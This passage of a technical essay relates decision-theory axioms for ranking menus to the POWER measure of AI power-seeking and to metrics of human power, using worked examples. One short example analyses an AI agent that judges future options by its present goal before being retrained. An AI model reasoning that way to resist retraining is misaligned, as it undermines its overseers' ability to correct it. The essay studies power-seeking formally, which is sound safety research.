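The argument assumes that the diner does not care when they learn the result of the toss. It also assumes that their later tastes satisfy independence, which people violate when they choose as in Allais's example. The second assumption holds for POWER, since every reward function satisfies independence. Choosing a policy is also much like ordering before the coin lands, because a policy fixes in advance what the agent will do in each state it might reach by chance.

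### The existence theorem and its correction

The theorem that matters for POWER is the fourth in the 2001 paper. It concerns rankings that one can describe by the additive formula

V(x) = ∫ max U(m, t) μ(dt), with m ranging over the lotteries on x and t over tastes.

Here U(m, t) is the expected utility of lottery m under taste t, and μ gives each taste a weight. With finitely many tastes, the integral is a weighted sum. If a menu's lotteries approach a best value without reaching it, the formula uses that value. As published in 2001, the theorem was that a ranking has such a formula exactly when it satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality and Independence, and that all the weights are positive if the ranking also satisfies Monotonicity.

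The part without Monotonicity was false. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in a corrigendum to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, credit Christopher Chambers with finding the error. The original proof assumed a form of continuity without establishing it. Their counterexample adds up infinitely many tastes, each with weight 1, and subtracts one further taste once for each of them. The added tastes lie at distances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on from the subtracted one, which shrink fast enough that the differences have a finite sum for every menu. But the positive and negative weights each add up to infinity, and no legitimate set of weights gives the same ranking.

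An extra axiom, L continuity, fixes the problem by preventing the value of a menu from changing out of proportion to a small change in the menu. The case that matters for POWER does not need this axiom. Dekel and colleagues prove that a ranking has an additive formula with positive weights exactly when it satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality, Independence and Monotonicity. The counterexample does not apply here because its negative weights make some menus worse than smaller menus they contain, which violates Monotonicity.

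The supplement shows why Monotonicity makes the extra axiom, L continuity, unnecessary. Take two menus x and y that are very close. Mix y with a little of the lottery that gives every outcome the same chance, and mix x with the same small amount of the menu of all lotteries. The second mixture contains the first, so by Monotonicity it is at least as good. This limits how much better y can be than x, as L continuity requires.

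The formula implies the axioms. The best lottery in the mixture λx + (1 − λ)z combines the best lotteries in x and z in the same proportions, so the mixture's value is λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(z), and Independence follows. Monotonicity holds because adding options to a menu cannot lower the maximum and no weight is negative.

The proof in the other direction begins with indifference to randomization, which implies that only the convex hull of a menu matters. A theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applied to menus instead of lotteries, then gives each menu a value V such that the value of any mixture of menus is the weighted average of their values.

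Next, the proof replaces each menu with its support function, which has one direction for each taste. Mixing two menus mixes their support functions in the same proportion, so V is a linear function of the support function.

Finally, a linear function of a finite list of numbers is a weighted sum of the entries. The Riesz representation theorem extends this to a list with one entry for every direction, provided V does not change too sharply. The resulting weights are the weights on tastes. Monotonicity ensures that none is negative, since a larger menu extends at least as far in every direction.

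Turning these weights into a goal distribution takes only rescaling. Dividing every weight by their total gives probabilities without changing the ranking. The tastes in the proof have utilities between −1 and 1. Adding 1 to each utility and halving the result gives rewards between 0 and 1, and changes the value of every menu in the same way. The formula is then

V(x) = E[ max m·r ], with m ranging over x and r drawn from a goal distribution D.

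This is the formula for POWER, with x in place of a state's menu. So any ranking of all menus that satisfies the five axioms ranks them by the expected value of the best choice under some D.

### Nehring's version

Independence for menus relies on treating a mixture of menus as a lottery between them. Klaus Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999) avoids this step by building on the work of Leonard Savage, who in 1954 showed how to infer a person's probabilities from their choices among bets. Savage's basic object is an act, which assigns a result to every way the world might turn out. Nehring lets the results be menus, as in "if the ferry runs, the menu on the island; if not, the menu at the harbor".

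Nehring assumes Savage's axioms for these acts and adds "indirect stochastic dominance", an axiom that expresses a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". A person whose ranking satisfies these axioms again values an act by the expected utility of the best option they will have. The method also gives a simple proof of Kreps's theorem.

According to Dekel and colleagues, Nehring's tastes take only two values, so each one sorts the options into acceptable and unacceptable. The tastes in the proof of Kreps's theorem do the same. Such tastes suit a diner who will be satisfied with any of several dishes. The 2001 theorem is a closer match for POWER, because a reward function can give a different number to every state and the menus behind POWER already consist of lotteries.

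### Reading the tastes "as if"

These are all representation theorems, so if a ranking violates even one axiom, no goal distribution can reproduce it. The host who wants all three dishes and the cautious diner both have such rankings. If the axioms hold, at least one distribution reproduces the ranking, even if nobody had that distribution in mind.

For example, a diner who simply prefers longer menus, with three dishes available, likes any two dishes better than any one, and all three best of all. Dekel and colleagues reproduce this ranking with three tastes, each of which gives 2 to a different favorite dish and 1 to the others. A menu's score is the sum of the values each taste gives to its best dish on the menu, so one dish scores 4, two score 5 and three score 6. The diner has no favorite dish and only counts them. The theorem establishes only that they rank menus as if they might later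 have any of three favorites.

Kreps later reinterpreted such a ranking, proposing that it could come from someone who expects surprises but cannot list them. Dekel and colleagues take this as their main motivation, but if the person really foresees every taste in the formula, it is unclear in what sense anything is unforeseen. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the person has the tastes in mind or the formula only describes the choices of someone who could not imagine the situations that might arise.

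In *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 2003), a person may prefer a larger menu because they are unsure what they will want, or because they value freedom of choice for its own sake. The same theorem applies in both cases, but in the second case the items in the formula are aspects of freedom instead of possible future wants. *On the Multi-Preference Approach to Evaluating Opportunities* also uses Kreps's result to describe rankings of opportunities by several preferences. It proposes a further condition, "closedness under compromise", to distinguish the flexibility interpretation from interpretations in which opportunities have value in themselves.

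The same caution applies to AI agents. Suppose a researcher ranks every menu by how much power it seems to give an agent, without writing down a goal distribution. If the ranking satisfies the five axioms, some goal distribution D would produce the same ranking. That D summarizes the researcher's judgements about menus but is not a forecast of AI agents' goals, and the researcher might reject it as one after seeing it written out.

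## Checking which axioms a power measure accepts

For a fixed goal distribution D and discount rate γ, let V(x) again be the expected value of the best choice from menu x. When x is a state's menu, V(x) is that state's POWER. Ranking all menus by V satisfies the five axioms, each for a simple reason. The cases that the axioms rule out take longer to identify, and some are quite ordinary.

### Completeness, continuity and nontriviality

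V satisfies weak order because it gives every menu a number.

Completeness excludes rankings that leave some pairs of agents uncompared. For example, one agent might have a large bank account but be able to run on only one computer, while another has no money but can copy itself to any computer. A researcher might decline to say which has more power, without believing that they have exactly the same amount. Giving the first agent another dollar tests whether the researcher considers them tied. If they were exactly tied, the first agent would now have more power, provided that the dollar helps with at least one goal. A researcher who still declines to choose has an incomplete ranking, and V cannot reproduce it under any D.

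Continuity holds because the rewards in D are bounded, so a small change in the lotteries on a menu causes only a small change in the expected reward of the best one. This rules out absolute priorities, such as ranking every state in which the agent can guarantee its survival above every state in which it can't. Under that ranking, lowering a risk of destruction from one in a billion to zero would lift a state above every state where some risk remains, however good the other options there are. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same reduction would change V by at most a billionth.

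Nontriviality requires only that D give some probability to goals under which some states are better than others. Under such a goal, the best state is better than the lottery that gives every state the same chance. The menu of all lotteries therefore has a higher value than the menu containing only that lottery.

### Monotonicity and the advantages of having fewer options

V satisfies Monotonicity because adding options cannot lower a maximum.

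Dekel and colleagues give three reasons why a person might prefer a smaller menu: commitment can have strategic value, some options are tempting, and a long menu can be hard to analyze.

Strategic commitment is compatible with POWER if the environment includes other people's reactions. Suppose an agent without money wants a loan. If it can default, the lender refuses, and the agent's only possible future is to stay poor. If a contract makes default impossible, the lender agrees, and the agent can either stay poor or borrow and repay. The contract removes an action but adds a possible future. Since a menu in the POWER formula lists lotteries over futures, the agent's menu is larger with the contract, and V ranks the two states accordingly. Commitment conflicts with the measure when a researcher counts actions instead of futures or treats the lender's behavior as fixed.

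Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a similar effect to give a robot a reason to make promises. The robot's objective is to increase human power, measured by how many goals a human can reach. They model the human as planning for the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Ruling out an action can never make that worst case worse, so the robot has an incentive to shrink its set of actions. It can do this without guessing what the human wants.

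Monotonicity can fail when people face temptation. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) studies people who know that an option they now consider inferior may tempt them later. Such a person has a preference for commitment if they strictly prefer some part of a menu to the whole. Gul and Pesendorfer replace Monotonicity with the assumption that combining two menus gives one that ranks between them. Dekel and colleagues point out that this assumption can also fail. Suppose one menu offers a healthy snack and a sweet one, and another offers the same healthy snack and a salty one. For somebody who may crave either sugar or salt, the combined menu can be worse than both because it exposes them to both cravings.

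V cannot describe this person, because it uses the same reward function to choose the lottery and to score the result. An AI agent could be in a similar position if its developers are about to retrain it. Suppose its present goal assigns 1 to outcome A and 0 to outcome B, and the retrained agent will prefer B. Judged by the present goal, a menu with only A is worth 1, and a menu with both is worth 0 because the retrained agent will choose B. If all the probability is on the present goal, POWER is 1 for both menus, because its formula holds the goal fixed.

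The complexity of long menus is a weaker argument against Monotonicity. *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) models a person who can find out what they want only by thinking, which takes effort. Monotonicity still holds because they choose how much to think, and they can always ignore the added options and think exactly as they would have with the shorter menu. Ergin and Sarver add that regret could violate Monotonicity, if a person suffers from having passed over what turns out to be the best option.

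### Independence and POWER-seeking actions

V satisfies Independence because mixing two menus mixes their values in the same proportion:

V(λx + (1 − λ)z) = λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(z).

Turner and colleagues rely on this property when they define a POWER-seeking action. An action may lead to several next states, so they average the POWER of those states, weighted by probability. One action seeks more POWER than another if its average is at least as high.

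Suppose one action leads to R1, from which the agent can stay in either of two places. With even, independent rewards, R1 has a POWER of 2/3. A second action leads with equal probability to shutdown, which has a POWER of 1/2, or to a state from which the agent can reach and keep any of five places, which has a POWER of 5/6 when the discount rate is close to 1. The second action's average POWER is also 2/3, so the two actions tie. Because the definition requires only that POWER be "at least as high", each action technically counts as seeking more POWER than the other. By the equation above, 2/3 is also the value of the mixed menu, which contains every plan for what to do after each result of the gamble.

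The tie depends on averaging POWER itself. The logarithm and the square of POWER rank all states in the same order as POWER does, but averaging either one breaks the tie. The average logarithm favors the safe action (about −0.41, against −0.44 for the gamble), while the average square favors the gamble (0.47, against 0.44 for the safe action). A ranking of states therefore does not determine which risky actions seek power. Using the published definition also means choosing how to weigh a chance of having very little power against a chance of having a lot.

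Seeking POWER also does not mean acting optimally for most goals. In an example by Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with three reachable end states, and another leads to a state with only two of those three. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the first action is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a longer route to the best end state.

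### Agents that have to think before they choose

Independence is harder to defend for an agent with limited time to plan. In an example from Ergin and Sarver, a coin toss decides whether a diner goes to a seafood restaurant or a steak restaurant, each with two dishes. If working out what they want takes effort, the diner will prefer to order after the toss, because then they need to think about only one menu. Ergin and Sarver call this preference "aversion to contingent planning".

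In one version, thinking is free but the diner has time to consider only one restaurant. Suppose the two dishes at each restaurant are equally likely to be the one they want, and the wanted dish is worth 1 and the other 0. Each menu alone is worth 1, since the diner can think about it and order correctly. If they must order in advance, they order correctly at one restaurant and guess at the other, so the mixed menu is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Independence implies that a mix of two equally good menus is just as good as either, so this diner violates it.

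Ergin and Sarver replace Independence with weaker conditions, including aversion to contingent planning. Another condition concerns a diner whose order counts only with some probability, and who otherwise receives a fixed lottery. Replacing that lottery with a different one must not change how the diner ranks menus, because it doesn't affect how much thinking about the order is worth. Changing the probability can change the ranking, because thinking hard is less useful when the order probably won't count.

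They also show that Independence holds exactly when the ranking can be explained by a single way of thinking, not necessarily a thorough one, that is best for every menu. So a ranking that satisfies Independence can be described as if the agent planned without effort, but it is not evidence that the agent can do so. In *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, de Oliveira and Mensch (2025) continue this line of work with two axioms that characterize a common type of attention cost, in which each belief the agent might end up with contributes its own term.

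For an AI agent with limited computing time, the value of an action can depend on when the agent plans. Suppose an action leads by chance to one of two complicated states. If the agent can plan after seeing which state it has reached, averaging the values of the two states is appropriate. If it has to work out a complete policy beforehand, the action may be worth less. POWER is the same in both cases because it is calculated as if every optimal policy were already known.

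### Caution about goals and unreliable outcomes

Caution can make mixed menus better, even though contingent planning makes them worse. Dekel and colleagues had asked for an example of a sensible response to unforeseen events that violates their axioms. *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity* (Epstein, Marinacci and Seo, 2007) offers an agent who knows that their picture of the future leaves out details that could matter. The agent cannot settle on one probability distribution over tastes, so they keep a set of distributions, calculate the expected value of the best choice under each, and value the menu at the lowest result.

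A researcher who is unsure which D to use might score each state by its worst case across several plausible choices. Let A and B be dead ends. One plausible D gives A an average reward of 0.8 and B an average of 0.2, and another gives them the reverse, so each has a worst-case score of 0.2. But a state that leads to A or B with equal probability scores 0.5 under both distributions, so its worst-case score is 0.5. Under any single D, that state's score would be halfway between the scores of A and B, so it could not be higher than both.

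Epstein and colleagues explain the appeal of mixing by imagining an opponent who fills in the missing details to the agent's disadvantage. If a coin decides between A and B before the opponent acts, the opponent can spoil whichever one came up, but if the coin lands afterwards, the opponent may be unable to spoil both. Dekel and colleagues defend Independence by treating the two timings as equivalent, a step that someone this cautious would reject.

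Another kind of caution concerns options that might not work. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric, a person's power is the logarithm, to base 2, of

Σ (probability of reaching the goal)^ζ, summed over all possible goals.

The number ζ controls how much reliability counts. If someone can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2. If they can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. At ζ = 1 the two sums are equal. Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2, which gives one bit of power for the choice between certain outcomes and none for the choice between coin tosses.

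POWER may also favor the certain outcomes here. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the certain outcomes score about 0.67 and the coin tosses about 0.62. An average of two rewards is less often extreme than a single reward, so there is less to gain from choosing between two averages. This effect disappears at a dead end, where there is only one option. Under a symmetric D, a dead end scores the same whether its outcome is certain or random. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, a certain dead end has a power of 0 bits, while an even lottery between two dead ends has −1 bit, because 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 and log₂(1/2) = −1. This violates Independence, which requires an even lottery between two equally good dead ends to be as good as either.

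In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the condition ζ > 1 from axioms. Under the important one, Reliability Preference, power rises if a goal that is already easier to reach becomes easier still while a harder one becomes harder by the same amount. They also consider stricter axioms about mixtures for the part of the formula that links a person's chances now to their chances in the next state, but judge them hard to defend outside theories of rational choice. They use plain averaging there because it is the simplest formula.

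### Agents that do not know their own options

Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER for bounded agents provides a test of Monotonicity. Their environment has an enormous number of actions. The agent starts outside two states, the plain room and the locked room, and half of the actions lead to each. The plain room has two final places, both easy to reach. The locked room has three, but two of them each require one particular action, like the combination of a safe.

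Turner and colleagues follow an agent through three stages of knowledge, counting only the reward of the place where it ends up:

- At first the agent knows nothing and acts at random. It gets the average of a single draw, which is 1/2 for rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- Later it knows everything except the two combinations. It can choose the best of three final places, and its score rises to 3/4.
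- Finally it knows the whole environment and can choose the best of five, for a score of 5/6.

The environment stays the same, so the whole increase comes from knowledge. Learning the combinations also changes the power-seeking action from going to the plain room to going to the locked room.

This does not violate Monotonicity. If an agent takes the best of the options it knows, its score is the expected value of its best choice from a smaller menu, and adding an option it doesn't know about leaves that score unchanged. However, the score no longer depends only on the menu of what is possible. A second locked room with the combinations written on the door would offer the same final places, but this agent would score 3/4 there instead of 1/2. To apply the menu theorems, one has to replace that menu with the menu of what the agent knows how to do.

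Monotonicity fails for the agent that acts at random. Suppose D gives A an average reward of 0.9 and B an average of 0.1. A state in which every action leads to A scores 0.9. If half of the actions lead to B instead, the score falls to 0.5, even though the agent can now reach both A and B. Monotonicity can also fail for Heitzig and Potham's metric. They model people as acting partly from habit and partly by choosing better actions more often than worse ones, so adding a useless action can make the useful ones less likely. Ergin and Sarver's defense of Monotonicity does not cover these agents, because it requires an agent that can ignore an option.

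### Assumptions that the axioms do not contain

The agent in the POWER formula knows its goal before it chooses, so the maximum is inside the average. If the agent knew nothing about its goal, it could only pick the lottery with the highest average reward, and with uniformly distributed rewards R1 would be worth 1/2 instead of 2/3. If it had a 50% chance of learning its goal in time, R1 would be worth 7/12. This matters for assistance games, where an AI system starts out unsure what a human wants and learns it by interacting with them.

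A power measure can satisfy all five axioms whether or not the agent knows its goal. An agent with partial information acts on the average of the reward functions that are still possible, so its score is still the expected value of its best choice, but with a distribution over these averages in place of D. Ergin and Sarver use the same method to represent what a person learns by thinking as a distribution over utility functions. The distribution inferred from a ranking may therefore describe what the agent will know about its goal rather than the goals themselves.

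This works if the agent chooses by expected value. Epstein and colleagues also consider an agent who still has only a vague idea of their tastes when choosing, and picks the lottery with the best worst case. Such an agent can gain by tossing a coin between two options on the menu, which never helps an agent with a known reward function.

Many calculations also assume that D is symmetric, meaning it doesn't change when outcomes swap their rewards. This adds an axiom that renaming the outcomes must not change the ranking of menus. A D that favors shutdown satisfies the five axioms but not this one. Heitzig and Potham adopt a comparable condition, Neutrality, under which power depends on how attainable the goals are and not on which goals they are.

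### Describing the same world with more states

The scores symmetry produces depend on how the researcher divides the world into states, even though symmetry seems neutral among goals. Suppose the agent can go to room A or room B and then stays there forever. If only its final location counts and each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, its score is the expected value of the larger reward, which is 2/3.

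Now suppose room B has a lamp that the agent can leave on or off. A researcher who records the lamp's state counts three final states instead of two. If each has its own independent reward, the score is the average of the largest of three draws, or 3/4. Recording the lamp changes the score without changing the building or the agent's abilities.

Splitting a state can also lower the score. If the lamp ends up on or off at random with equal probability, going to room B is worth the average of two independent rewards. The agent then chooses between one draw and the average of two others, and the expected value of the better option is 31/48, or about 0.65.

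The ranking of two states can also change. Suppose one state leads to rooms A and B, and another leads to three different rooms without lamps. The scores are 2/3 and 3/4, so the state with three rooms ranks higher. If the lamp in room B has three settings and the researcher records them, the state with two rooms has four final outcomes and ranks higher, with a score of 4/5.

A researcher can avoid this by giving every version of room B the same reward, which returns the score to 2/3. But this D is not symmetric over the longer list of states. Swapping the rewards of room A and "room B, lamp on" would leave the reward of "room B, lamp off" unchanged, so the two versions of room B would no longer match. Someone who wants symmetry therefore has to decide first which differences between states an agent might care about.

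In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham define goals as sets of states, so "being in room B" can remain a single goal however many lamps the room contains. They considered treating each final state as a separate goal, but rejected this partly because it works badly when the world is described in more detail.

In the most extreme case, each state includes a permanent record of every action the agent has selected, even those that had no effect because the agent was already shut down. If nothing happens by chance and the same number of actions is always available, every state leads to a branching tree of later states with the same shape. With independent rewards, all states, including shutdown, then have the same POWER. The earlier differences return if rewards depend only on what happens in the world and not on the record, but that again requires a D under which many states always share the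 same reward.

### The five axioms in brief

| Axiom | How POWER meets it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | Scores are numbers | Situations that are neither ranked nor exactly tied |
| Continuity | Rewards are bounded | Absolute priority for one concern, such as certain survival |
| Nontriviality | At least some goals in D favor some states over others | Indifference among all menus |
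| Monotonicity | Adding options cannot lower a maximum | Temptation, regret, and agents that cannot ignore bad options |
| Independence | The best choice from a mixed menu is the mixture of the best choices | Costly planning, worst-case caution over several goal distributions, and extra credit for reliable outcomes |

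## Testing how much a ranking reveals about goals

If a ranking of menus satisfies the five axioms, at least one goal distribution D reproduces it. To learn anything about goals from the ranking, one also has to know which other distributions reproduce it.

### Two lists of tastes for one ranking

Rankings of menus of ordinary dishes reveal very little. Take the diner from before who prefers longer menus, with steak, chicken and tofu available. One list of three tastes already explained this ranking, with a favorite dish in each taste and a tie between the other two. Dekel and colleagues give another list that works just as well, in which no taste has a tie:

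| Dish | Utilities in the list with ties | Utilities in the list without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Tofu | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Without ties, menus of one, two and three dishes score 3, 5 and 6, so this list also ranks menus by length, even though it shares no tastes with the first list. A combined list of all six tastes gives the same ranking, so the number of tastes on a list doesn't show how unsure the diner is.

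An observer cannot even tell from the ranking whether the diner adds the values of different tastes. Suppose a diner uses the list with ties, but multiplies the best values under the first two tastes and adds the best value under the third. Any single dish scores 3, steak with chicken scores 5, the other pairs score 4, and all three dishes score 6. Dekel and colleagues find three other tastes for which simply adding the best values ranks all these menus in the same order.

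Lotteries can separate the two lists. Suppose a short menu offers a choice between steak for certain and an even chance of chicken or tofu. A long menu adds a third option, an even chance of steak or chicken.

With the ties, both menus score 5, because the extra lottery never beats the better of the other two options. Without the ties, the short menu scores 4.5 and the long menu scores 5. The difference comes from one taste, which gives 2 to chicken, 1 to steak and 0 to tofu. Under that taste, both options on the short menu are worth 1, while the extra lottery is worth 1.5. Indifference between the menus therefore rules out the list without ties, and a preference for the long menu rules out the list with them.

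### Finding the tastes but not their probabilities

A ranking of all menus of lotteries determines the tastes completely, if utility functions that rank all lotteries alike count as the same taste. Dekel and colleagues prove that if a finite list of expected-utility tastes reproduces a ranking, every other such list contains exactly the same tastes, not counting tastes that never affect the ranking. Lists that include tastes that don't follow expected utility may also reproduce the ranking, but they are always longer.

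The proof constructs a pair of menus that would reveal any difference between two lists. Suppose two lists reproduce the same ranking, but only one includes a taste t. In the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes, each taste on either list has a straight line joining lotteries that are equally good under that taste. The lotteries on the worse side of every line form a menu, and the lines are placed so that each forms part of the menu's edge.

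The larger menu has a higher best value than the smaller one only under t. It therefore ranks higher when the list includes t, but the two menus tie when t is removed, so the two lists cannot reproduce the same ranking.

One can therefore learn something about the goals behind a power ranking. Tarsney describes two goal distributions that treat all outcomes alike. In the first, the agent wants to avoid a single outcome and values all the others equally. In the second, it wants a single outcome and nothing else. An agent that can choose between two certain outcomes can already avoid any one outcome, so a third option adds nothing if D contains only goals of the first kind. If D contains only goals of the second kind, the third option helps whenever it is the outcome the agent wants.

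Two researchers' rankings can also be compared this way. If the second researcher values every added option that the first does, then the second's list includes every taste on the first's.

The ranking still doesn't reveal how probable each taste is. The earlier diner had a 90% chance of wanting steak and a 10% chance of wanting chicken, and multiplying each value by its probability gave 0.9 and 0.1. Another diner is equally likely to want either but craves steak much more strongly, valuing steak at 1.8 when wanted and chicken at 0.2. The products are again 0.9 and 0.1, so the two diners rank all menus identically.

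In general, doubling a taste's utilities and halving its probability leaves the ranking of menus unchanged. (If the probabilities no longer add up to 1, they can all be divided by their total without affecting the ranking.) *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) shows that two lists produce the same ranking if and only if their tastes match one to one and the product of probability and utility scale is the same for each taste, apart from a single factor common to all of them. The ranking therefore cannot show whether a taste matters a lot because it is likely or because the differences in utility under it are large.

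### Why POWER needs comparable rewards

For POWER, a ranking of menus therefore determines only the product of a goal's probability under D and the scale of its rewards.

This affects the earlier example in which an agent might have the goal of being shut down. With a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0 elsewhere, shutdown tied with R1 when this goal had a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. If a researcher instead sets the reward for shutdown to 0.1, an agent with this goal behaves exactly as before, but the tie now requires a probability of 62.5%. A change of units that affects no agent's behavior can therefore decide which state has more POWER.

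Averaging over goals thus assumes that rewards under different goals are comparable, so that a gain of 0.1 under one goal counts as much as the same gain under any other. The usual choice of independent, uniformly distributed rewards also makes this assumption. Suppose only outcomes A and B are possible. One draw from D might give them rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, and another 0.5 and 0.6. An agent would choose B in both cases, but being able to choose B instead of A adds eight times as much to the average in the first case.

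There are only two tastes here, preferring A and preferring B. The uniform distribution contains infinitely many reward functions, but it ranks menus of lotteries over A and B in the same order as a coin toss between two reward functions, one giving 1 to A and 0 to B and the other giving 0 to A and 1 to B. The scores differ, since a menu with both outcomes scores 2/3 under the uniform distribution and 1 under the coin toss.

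One response is to fix the scale by a rule. Heitzig and Potham's metric measures success at each goal on a scale from 0 to 1, which they point out avoids the problem of arbitrary utility scales. It also rules out "utility monsters", whose enormous utilities would dominate any sum.

A similar rule for POWER would rescale every reward function so that its worst state gets 0 and its best gets 1. This makes the scores well defined, but it gives an agent with weak preferences the same influence as one with strong preferences. The scale also depends on which states the researcher includes. If three states have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, adding a fourth with a reward of 10 shrinks the gap between the first two from 0.5 to 0.05, even if the agent can never reach the fourth state.

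A researcher who wants only a ranking doesn't need to separate probability from scale, because the ranking depends only on their product. Predicting behavior requires the probabilities themselves. Turner and colleagues define the probability that an action is optimal as the probability, under D, of drawing a reward function for which some optimal policy takes that action. This depends on the probabilities of goals but not on their scales. Of the two diners with identical rankings, one will order steak on 90% of evenings and the other on 50%. Similarly, two goal distributions can give every state the same POWER but lead to different predictions about what an agent will probably do.

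### A test for rankings of states

These results assume a ranking of all menus, but an environment supplies only one menu per state at a given discount rate. A ranking of a few states might fit many goal distributions, or it might fit none. One can derive a test for this from two facts. The first is the rule that mixing menus mixes their best values in the same proportion. The second, which Dekel and colleagues use in their proofs, is that if each menu includes all mixtures of its own lotteries, one menu lies inside another exactly when the first menu's best value is no higher than the second's under every taste.

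Suppose a researcher ranks n states in a strict order. Let M₁ be the convex hull of the menu of the highest state, M₂ that of the next, and so on down to Mₙ. Choose weights λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ₋₁ that are not negative and add up to 1, and form two mixtures:

higher mixture = λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂ + … + λₙ₋₁Mₙ₋₁

lower mixture = λ₁M₂ + λ₂M₃ + … + λₙ₋₁Mₙ

Each menu has the same weight in the higher mixture as the menu ranked just below it has in the lower one. Some D fits the order unless some choice of weights puts the higher mixture inside the lower one.

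No D can fit if this happens. With a D that fits, each menu is worth more than the one just below it, so the higher mixture must be worth more than the lower one. But Monotonicity implies that a menu cannot be worth more than another menu that contains it.

The proof of the converse uses the gaps between the best values of neighboring menus. Each reward function gives a list of n − 1 gaps (M₁ minus M₂, M₂ minus M₃, and so on). A distribution D averages these lists, and it fits the order if every entry in the average is positive. If no average has all positive entries, a standard theorem about separating convex sets provides weights for which the weighted sum of the gaps is zero or negative under every reward function. The best value of the higher mixture is then never above that of the lower mixture, so the higher mixture lies inside the lower one. By the same geometry, if some D fits an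 order of n states, so does a D with at most n − 1 reward functions.

The test never rules out any ranking of shutdown, L1 and R1. Their menus have no outcomes in common, so the higher mixture always includes some outcome that the lower mixture lacks. All six strict orders of these states fit some D, so a researcher's ranking of the three cannot show that they judge power in a way POWER could not reproduce.

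Other pairs of states in the same environment do restrict the ranking. An agent that starts at L2 must first move to L1. At γ = 0.5, the lotteries on its menu give L2 a probability of at most 1/3, compared with 2/3 for an agent that starts at L1. The menu of L2 therefore lies inside the menu of L1, and no D gives L2 more POWER than L1.

The mixtures matter when no menu lies inside another. Suppose there are three permanent rooms, and three states that each lead to a room in one step:

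- From Fork, the agent can choose room 1 or room 2.
- From Slide, it can only go to room 3.
- From Wheel, it has no choice, and chance sends it to room 1 with probability 1/4, room 2 with probability 1/4 or room 3 with probability 1/2.

Ranking the menus by the number of rooms an agent might end up in puts Wheel first with three, Fork second with two and Slide last with one. We can test this order by comparing two mixtures. The higher mixture gives Wheel a weight of 2/3 and Fork 1/3, while the lower gives Fork 2/3 and Slide 1/3. Every lottery in either mixture has a 1/3 chance of room 3. The chance of room 1 ranges from 1/6 to 1/2 in the higher mixture and from 0 to 2/3 in the lower one. The higher mixture therefore lies inside the lower one, so no D fits this order.

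There is also a direct explanation. An agent that tosses a coin between Fork and Slide, and chooses at random if it gets Fork, faces the same lottery as an agent at Wheel. Wheel is therefore worth at most the average of Fork and Slide, and cannot rank above both. The four orders that do not put Wheel first all fit some D, and a single reward function is enough for each:

| Order | Rewards of rooms 1, 2 and 3 | Fork | Slide | Wheel |
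|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, Slide, Wheel | 1, 0, 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Fork, Wheel, Slide | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Slide, Fork, Wheel | 0.9, 0, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Slide, Wheel, Fork | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

When a researcher ranks three states in one of these orders, the ranking does not show whether the researcher is certain of the agent's goal or is averaging over thousands of possible goals.

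More menus would narrow the possibilities. The researcher could be asked to rank the same states at several discount rates, or to rank states in imaginary environments designed to separate particular goals. Economists study a related design problem in which people choose from menus instead of ranking them. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) examines which menus a planner must offer to learn someone's type of preference without learning their whole ranking of the alternatives. Only some ways of sorting preferences into types are identifiable this way, so there may be no menus that reveal what a planner wants to learn.

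### Watching what people order

Even a complete ranking of menus can't separate probabilities from scales, so doing that requires another kind of evidence. Ahn and Sarver combine a ranking of menus with data on how often the person later chooses each option.

The frequencies and the ranking together determine how often each taste occurs and how much is at stake when it does, apart from the choice of a unit of utility common to all tastes. The frequencies alone show only how often each taste occurs, and the ranking alone shows only the product of the two quantities. If the products for steak and chicken are 0.9 and 0.1, and the diner orders each dish on half of all evenings, then both tastes have a probability of 1/2 and getting steak when the diner wants it matters nine times as much as getting chicken when the diner wants that.

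This works only if the diner correctly predicts their own choices, and Ahn and Sarver find two conditions that are equivalent to such foresight. One is that if adding an option makes a menu better, the diner sometimes chooses that option. The other is roughly the reverse, that if the diner sometimes chooses an option, adding it makes the menu better. The second condition needs an exception for ties, because a diner offered two identical dishes might toss a coin and order the one that added nothing. Ahn and Sarver therefore apply it only when the diner would still sometimes choose the option after any small change to it or to the rest of the menu.

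A diner who satisfies only the first condition may have tastes they did not foresee, such as a craving for fish that never affected their choice of restaurant. The frequencies still reveal the probability of this craving, but nothing reveals its scale. A diner who satisfies only the second condition may value options they never choose, which suggests they value freedom of choice for its own sake.

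With POWER, the researcher ranks the menus and an AI agent makes the later choices, so there is less reason to expect the ranking and the choices to match. Suppose a researcher ranks shutdown and R1 as exactly tied, but only 1% of agents have the goal of being shut down. If rewards under the other goals are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a reward of 16.5 for shutdown under that goal would explain the tie. But the researcher may instead have thought that the goal was more common. Ahn and Sarver's method attributes the whole difference to the scale of rewards, because it assumes that the ranking reflects the correct probabilities.

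### Using information that arrives before the choice

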